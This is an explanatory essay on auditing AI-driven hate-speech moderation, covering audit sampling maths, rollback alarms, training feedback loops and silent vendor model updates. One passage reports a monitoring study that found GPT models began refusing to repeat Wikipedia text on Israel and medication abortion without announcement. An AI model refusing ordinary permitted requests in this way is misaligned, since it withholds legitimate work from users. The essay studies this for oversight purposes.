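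### Douek's case for overseeing the system

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that because no platform can get every decision right, each has to choose which mistakes it would rather make, and the public should hold it to account for that choice.

Lawmakers usually respond to bad moderation by requiring platforms to give each user more notices, explanations and appeals. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, calls the result "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter most are made before any appeal. If a reviewer restores the bus post on appeal, the threshold, the training data and the policy on quoted insults stay the same, and the system will take down the next post like it.

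Appeals also give a lopsided picture of a platform's mistakes. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that the Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so this is hardly evidence that platforms wrongly remove 20 times as many posts as they wrongly leave up. A company that relied only on appeals would fix its over-enforcement but barely notice the hate speech it missed.

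Douek proposes that platforms publish yearly plans explaining how they will enforce their rules and what could go wrong, and then submit to audits. Douek also proposes separating moderators from the staff responsible for growth or government relations, who reportedly interfered with enforcement at Facebook. Douek doubts that sending every appeal to a person makes decisions more accurate, and asks those who think it does to provide data.

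### What averages leave out

Klonick, one of the scholars Douek criticises, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that researchers had described moderation as a system for years, and that individual decisions are part of that system. Audits can also become mere show, and Klonick cites factory research in which closer observation led people to hide what they were doing. Klonick warns, too, against letting a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on citizens' speech. Even Waldman, whose Jotwell review praises Douek's account, worries that compliance work could become a performance.

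There is also a moral objection to judging the system by its average. Suppose a new model makes 1,000 fewer mistakes a day on arguments about football and 50 more on posts in Tigrinya. The average improves, but people who write in Tigrinya are worse off, and the football fans' gain does nothing for them. Publishing results by language would expose this problem, but not a model that fails only on one Tigrinya dialect, and auditors can't break the figures down for every possible group. People with a right to complain can use it even if the auditors never thought of their group.

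Single cases can also uncover faults that nobody was measuring. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes two decisions about AI-generated videos of real people. In one, Meta's system automatically closed both a report and an appeal about a video ridiculing a volunteer who teaches menstrual health. In the other, the Board considered a fake video of a Scottish politician hateful, but Meta had left it up. An audit of removed posts would have missed both videos because they were still online. Appeals Centre Europe is starting to see recurring failures across thousands of disputes, according to Courthouse News, though it leaves regulators to decide when these amount to a systemic breach of the law.

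Douek accepts that an individual error can be the "canary in the coal mine" for a wider problem. It is still disputed whether a platform owes users a hearing even when it learns nothing from the case. For hate speech removals, Meta can probably afford both individual hearings and oversight of the whole system, since about 130 reviewers could have decided every possible appeal in the third quarter of 2025.

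### How many posts does an audit need?

Auditors should label a random sample of posts, including ones the platform left up, without seeing the model's verdicts. Since hate speech is rare, this takes a lot of labelling.

If a share π of posts is hateful, a random sample of *n* posts will contain about *n*π hateful ones, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(*n*π(1 − π))

Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of posts on Twitter were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 29 hateful ones, give or take 11. An auditor could find 20 in one quarter and 38 in the next even if nothing on the platform had changed. If the system had caught 23 of the 29, its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 90%. A group that receives 5% of the hate speech would account for only one or two of these posts, far too few to judge how well the system protects that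 group.

Auditors would need about 132,000 posts to reduce the margin of error to a tenth of the estimate. If three people label each post and each labeller handles 100 posts an hour, the work would take ten people about ten weeks. A large platform can easily afford that in English, but would find it much harder to afford in 80 languages.

The labels also have to be very accurate. If auditors mislabeled 0.3% of harmless posts as hateful, they would add about 30 false cases to the 29 real ones and roughly double the estimate.

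A stratified sample takes more posts from the groups where auditors expect to find hate speech, then weights the results to represent the whole platform. On Twitter, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores. The table shows what happens if auditors use more of their 10,000 labels on tweets in that range.

| Labels spent on the top 3.2% | Hateful posts found | Margin on the 0.29% estimate |
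|---:|---:|---:|
| 320 (a random sample) | 29 | ±0.11 points |
| 1,500 | 81 | ±0.09 points |
| 5,000 | 234 | ±0.11 points |

Using half the labels on the highest-scoring posts finds eight times as many hateful posts. This is very useful for studying how the system treats different groups or quoted insults among high-scoring posts. But it doesn't make the overall estimate more precise, because the other half of the hate speech is scattered among the low-scoring posts. On a platform with a million posts, each label there now represents almost 200 posts.

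Stratifying by the model's own score therefore does little to help auditors find hate speech that the model scores low. To find it, they need many more labels or information from outside the model, such as user reports or a list of new slang from people who hear it.

### Who can stop a faulty model?

Wrongful removals take much less work to monitor, because an auditor only has to sample what the platform took down. Suppose 9% of removals are normally wrong, roughly what Meta reports for Facebook. An auditor who checks 200 random removals a day will usually find about 18 mistakes, and almost never more than 30 by chance. If a fault doubles the error rate, the auditor will find about 36, and an alarm set at 30 will probably go off the same day. One person could do each day's check in two hours. A separate sample for each language would catch faults that affect only one language.

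The alarm is useful only if the person who hears it can switch the model off or bring back the previous one. That person shouldn't report to an executive who has promised to automate most reviews. The company also has to keep the old version ready to run, which may be impossible if it rents the model from a supplier that has retired that version. If the company switches the model off, it needs to have kept enough reviewers to take over the work.

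Before a new model goes live, it should pass a test on posts that its developers have never seen. The testers would need enough quotations, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs in each language to report results for each category separately. They should keep part of the test set unchanged so that they can compare one model with the next, and regularly replace the rest to keep up with slang.

Crises need their own procedures. Facebook has used what it calls "break-glass measures" before elections and during unrest, slowing the spread of posts and enforcing its rules more strictly. Douek told Hendrix that accepting more wrongful removals for a while may be reasonable, but that outsiders have no data to judge whether it works. A platform could at least decide in advance who can change the thresholds, when the change expires and which accounts it can penalize only with a person's approval. It could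 also audit a sample of the decisions after the crisis.

Two failures in October 2026 show why this planning matters, although neither involved hate speech. Meta temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, on the Saturday of its planned nationwide protests. In The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026), Meta blames automated systems that react to unusually high activity. Testing the company's hate speech model would not have revealed this fault, because the software was reacting to the account's behaviour, not its words. The Oversight Board also said No Kings should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives selected accounts extra review, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

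Meta also wrongly applied its fraud rules to advertisements for Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, days before an election. The Board said the case should have gone to an internal team of experts. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to measure how well its election safeguards worked and share the results. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports the Board's complaint that Meta still publishes only general activity counts, such as the number of accounts it removes.

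### Learning from reviewers while cutting their jobs

The Decoder reports that Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions while laying off outside contractors. Meta will therefore have fewer new decisions to train its models on as hate speech changes.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, gives the example of a juice box emoji that stands for Jews because the words sound alike. A model trained on decisions from before this code appeared may rate posts that use it as harmless with high confidence. If reviewers get only the posts rated with low confidence, they won't see these. If the company then trains its next model on the first model's decisions, the juice box posts will be labeled harmless in the training data.

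To stay reliable, such a model needs a steady supply of new human labels on a random sample of the posts it decided alone. Experienced reviewers should label these posts blind, in every language the model covers. If the model decides a million posts a day in one language and reviewers recheck one in 1,000, four people could give each rechecked post three labels. At 0.29% prevalence, they would find about 1,000 hateful posts a year, enough to notice a new code that becomes common but not one that stays rare. Local groups could supply examples of the rare ones.

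In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, similarly call for regular audits of how the models perform in practice, followed by "human-in-the-loop" retraining. Meta would need to keep enough skilled reviewers to do this.

This kind of loop has already occurred in research on toxic language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, Jigsaw's free scoring service. Researchers used its scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to evaluate the models. A model that had learned to overrate the toxicity of African American English could score well for doing so, because Perspective made the same mistake. Human labels made without Perspective would have exposed the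 problem.

### Letting AI count what AI missed

Meta announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure the prevalence of violating content, starting with its next reports. In the worst case, one model with one set of instructions would both remove hateful posts and count those left. It would already have removed every post it recognised as hateful, so it would find no more, and Meta would report a prevalence of zero however much coded hate was still online. Meta hasn't said that it will use the same model for both jobs. A different model would catch some of what the first missed, but both could still miss some of the same posts.

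The plan also has advantages. AI can label millions of views where people can label thousands, so chance affects the result much less. A model that stays the same applies the same standard every quarter, which people don't always do. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, and the company attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work.

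A company can correct an AI's count if people have measured its errors. If the AI flags a share *m* of views, finds a share *r* of the hateful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

true prevalence = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose the AI flags 0.5% of all views and catches 80% of the hateful ones. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless views, the true prevalence of hateful views is 0.25%. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, the true prevalence is 0.38%, about 50% higher. To tell those two error rates apart, people would have to label tens of thousands of randomly sampled views. They would also need a set of hateful posts found without the AI's help, because otherwise they would overestimate the share of hateful views it catches. They would have to repeat this work whenever the model or the policy changed, or enough new slang appeared.

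When Meta changes its measurement method, it should have people and the AI label the same views for a few quarters and publish both results. Its strongest evidence for LLM moderation is the fall in nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026, but AI was due to start helping with the measurement in that period, so part of the fall could reflect the change in method.

### Models that change without notice

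A platform that buys moderation from another company may not know when the model has changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a full list of changes. In 2023, researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts and found that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

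Perspective's developers had good reason to retrain it, since slurs and coded language change, and the new scores may have been better. But a platform that removed every post that scored above a fixed threshold would suddenly have removed far fewer posts, without anyone there deciding to.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system for detecting changes in language models' moderation from outside the companies that run them. It regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose substantially, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing some text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The study can't establish why the refusals changed, and refusing to repeat text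 is different from removing a hateful post, but the method would work just as well on a moderation model.

A platform could run a few thousand fixed posts through its model every day and compare the verdicts with the previous day's. Staff would investigate any sudden difference, although they would still have to judge whether the new verdicts were better. Where the supplier allows it, the platform should also stay on a named version until it has tested the next one. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service for offering an address that always leads to the latest model, because the model behind it may change.

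### Outside checks and who pays for them

Perspective, which Google funds, is also one of the few moderation tools that outsiders can test freely, but Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the tests that showed how it scored tweets in eight languages or posts about gay people. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts and ask Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

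The researchers set out ten requirements for a replacement for Perspective, including fixed versions, separate results for each language, independence from the systems it evaluates, and several funders so that no single funder can end it. They reviewed the available classifiers and found none that both gives reproducible results and comes with a clear statement of what it measures. Public money from Germany, Flanders and the EU supported their work, which makes them independent of the platforms. Researchers like them would benefit from the funding they call for, though this doesn't weaken their evidence about Perspective.

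Independent researchers can do little without data, and Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have restricted access to it. But the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and it requires platforms to send records of their moderation decisions to a public database. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used this database to audit moderation around a major election. The database includes the stated grounds for each restriction but not the post itself, so outsiders can count removals but can't tell which were mistakes. It also has no record of the hate speech that platforms left up. The Act also makes the largest platforms pay for yearly independent audits, but an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

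The Oversight Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, which is better access than most have. On 1 October, its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study that draws on this access. The Board asked the public how companies should audit such systems and decide which posts people should review. No finished report appears to have come out by early December. The report will be much more useful if it includes hate speech error rates for each language, but confidentiality may prevent that.

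The Board also relies on Meta for its funding (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). Douek observes in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that the Board has power over Meta only as long as Meta allows it. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an overseer needs funding that the company can't take back and members it can't dismiss without cause.

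Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations. The Board therefore can't make Meta withdraw a model, even after ordering it to restore a post that the model removed. According to Yoshino and Lemos, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations. Meta's own figure is 80%, but this includes recommendations it has only agreed to look into.

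Campaign groups don't depend on Meta's money, but they have their own priorities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that raises money from donations and memberships, is mainly concerned about wrongful removals. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), EFF proposes that software help human moderators instead of replacing them, and that people decide appeals. It also asks companies to audit their suppliers and to audit their own systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data.

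According to EFF, a leak revealed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, which presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes. Outsiders can't use an internal audit to hold a company to account if they only see it when someone leaks it.

CyberWell, which also seeks donations, worries more about the hate speech that platforms miss. In its comment to the Oversight Board, it raises coded language and the uneven treatment of popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. It also asks whether LLMs can enforce the rules in usernames and audio as well as in posts. An audit that sampled only the text of posts would miss hate speech in usernames and audio.

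EFF would probably fill a test set with harmless posts that moderation software wrongly removes, and CyberWell would probably fill one with antisemitic posts that the software misses. A platform could score well on either set alone by changing its threshold for removing posts, but it would have to improve the model to score well on both.
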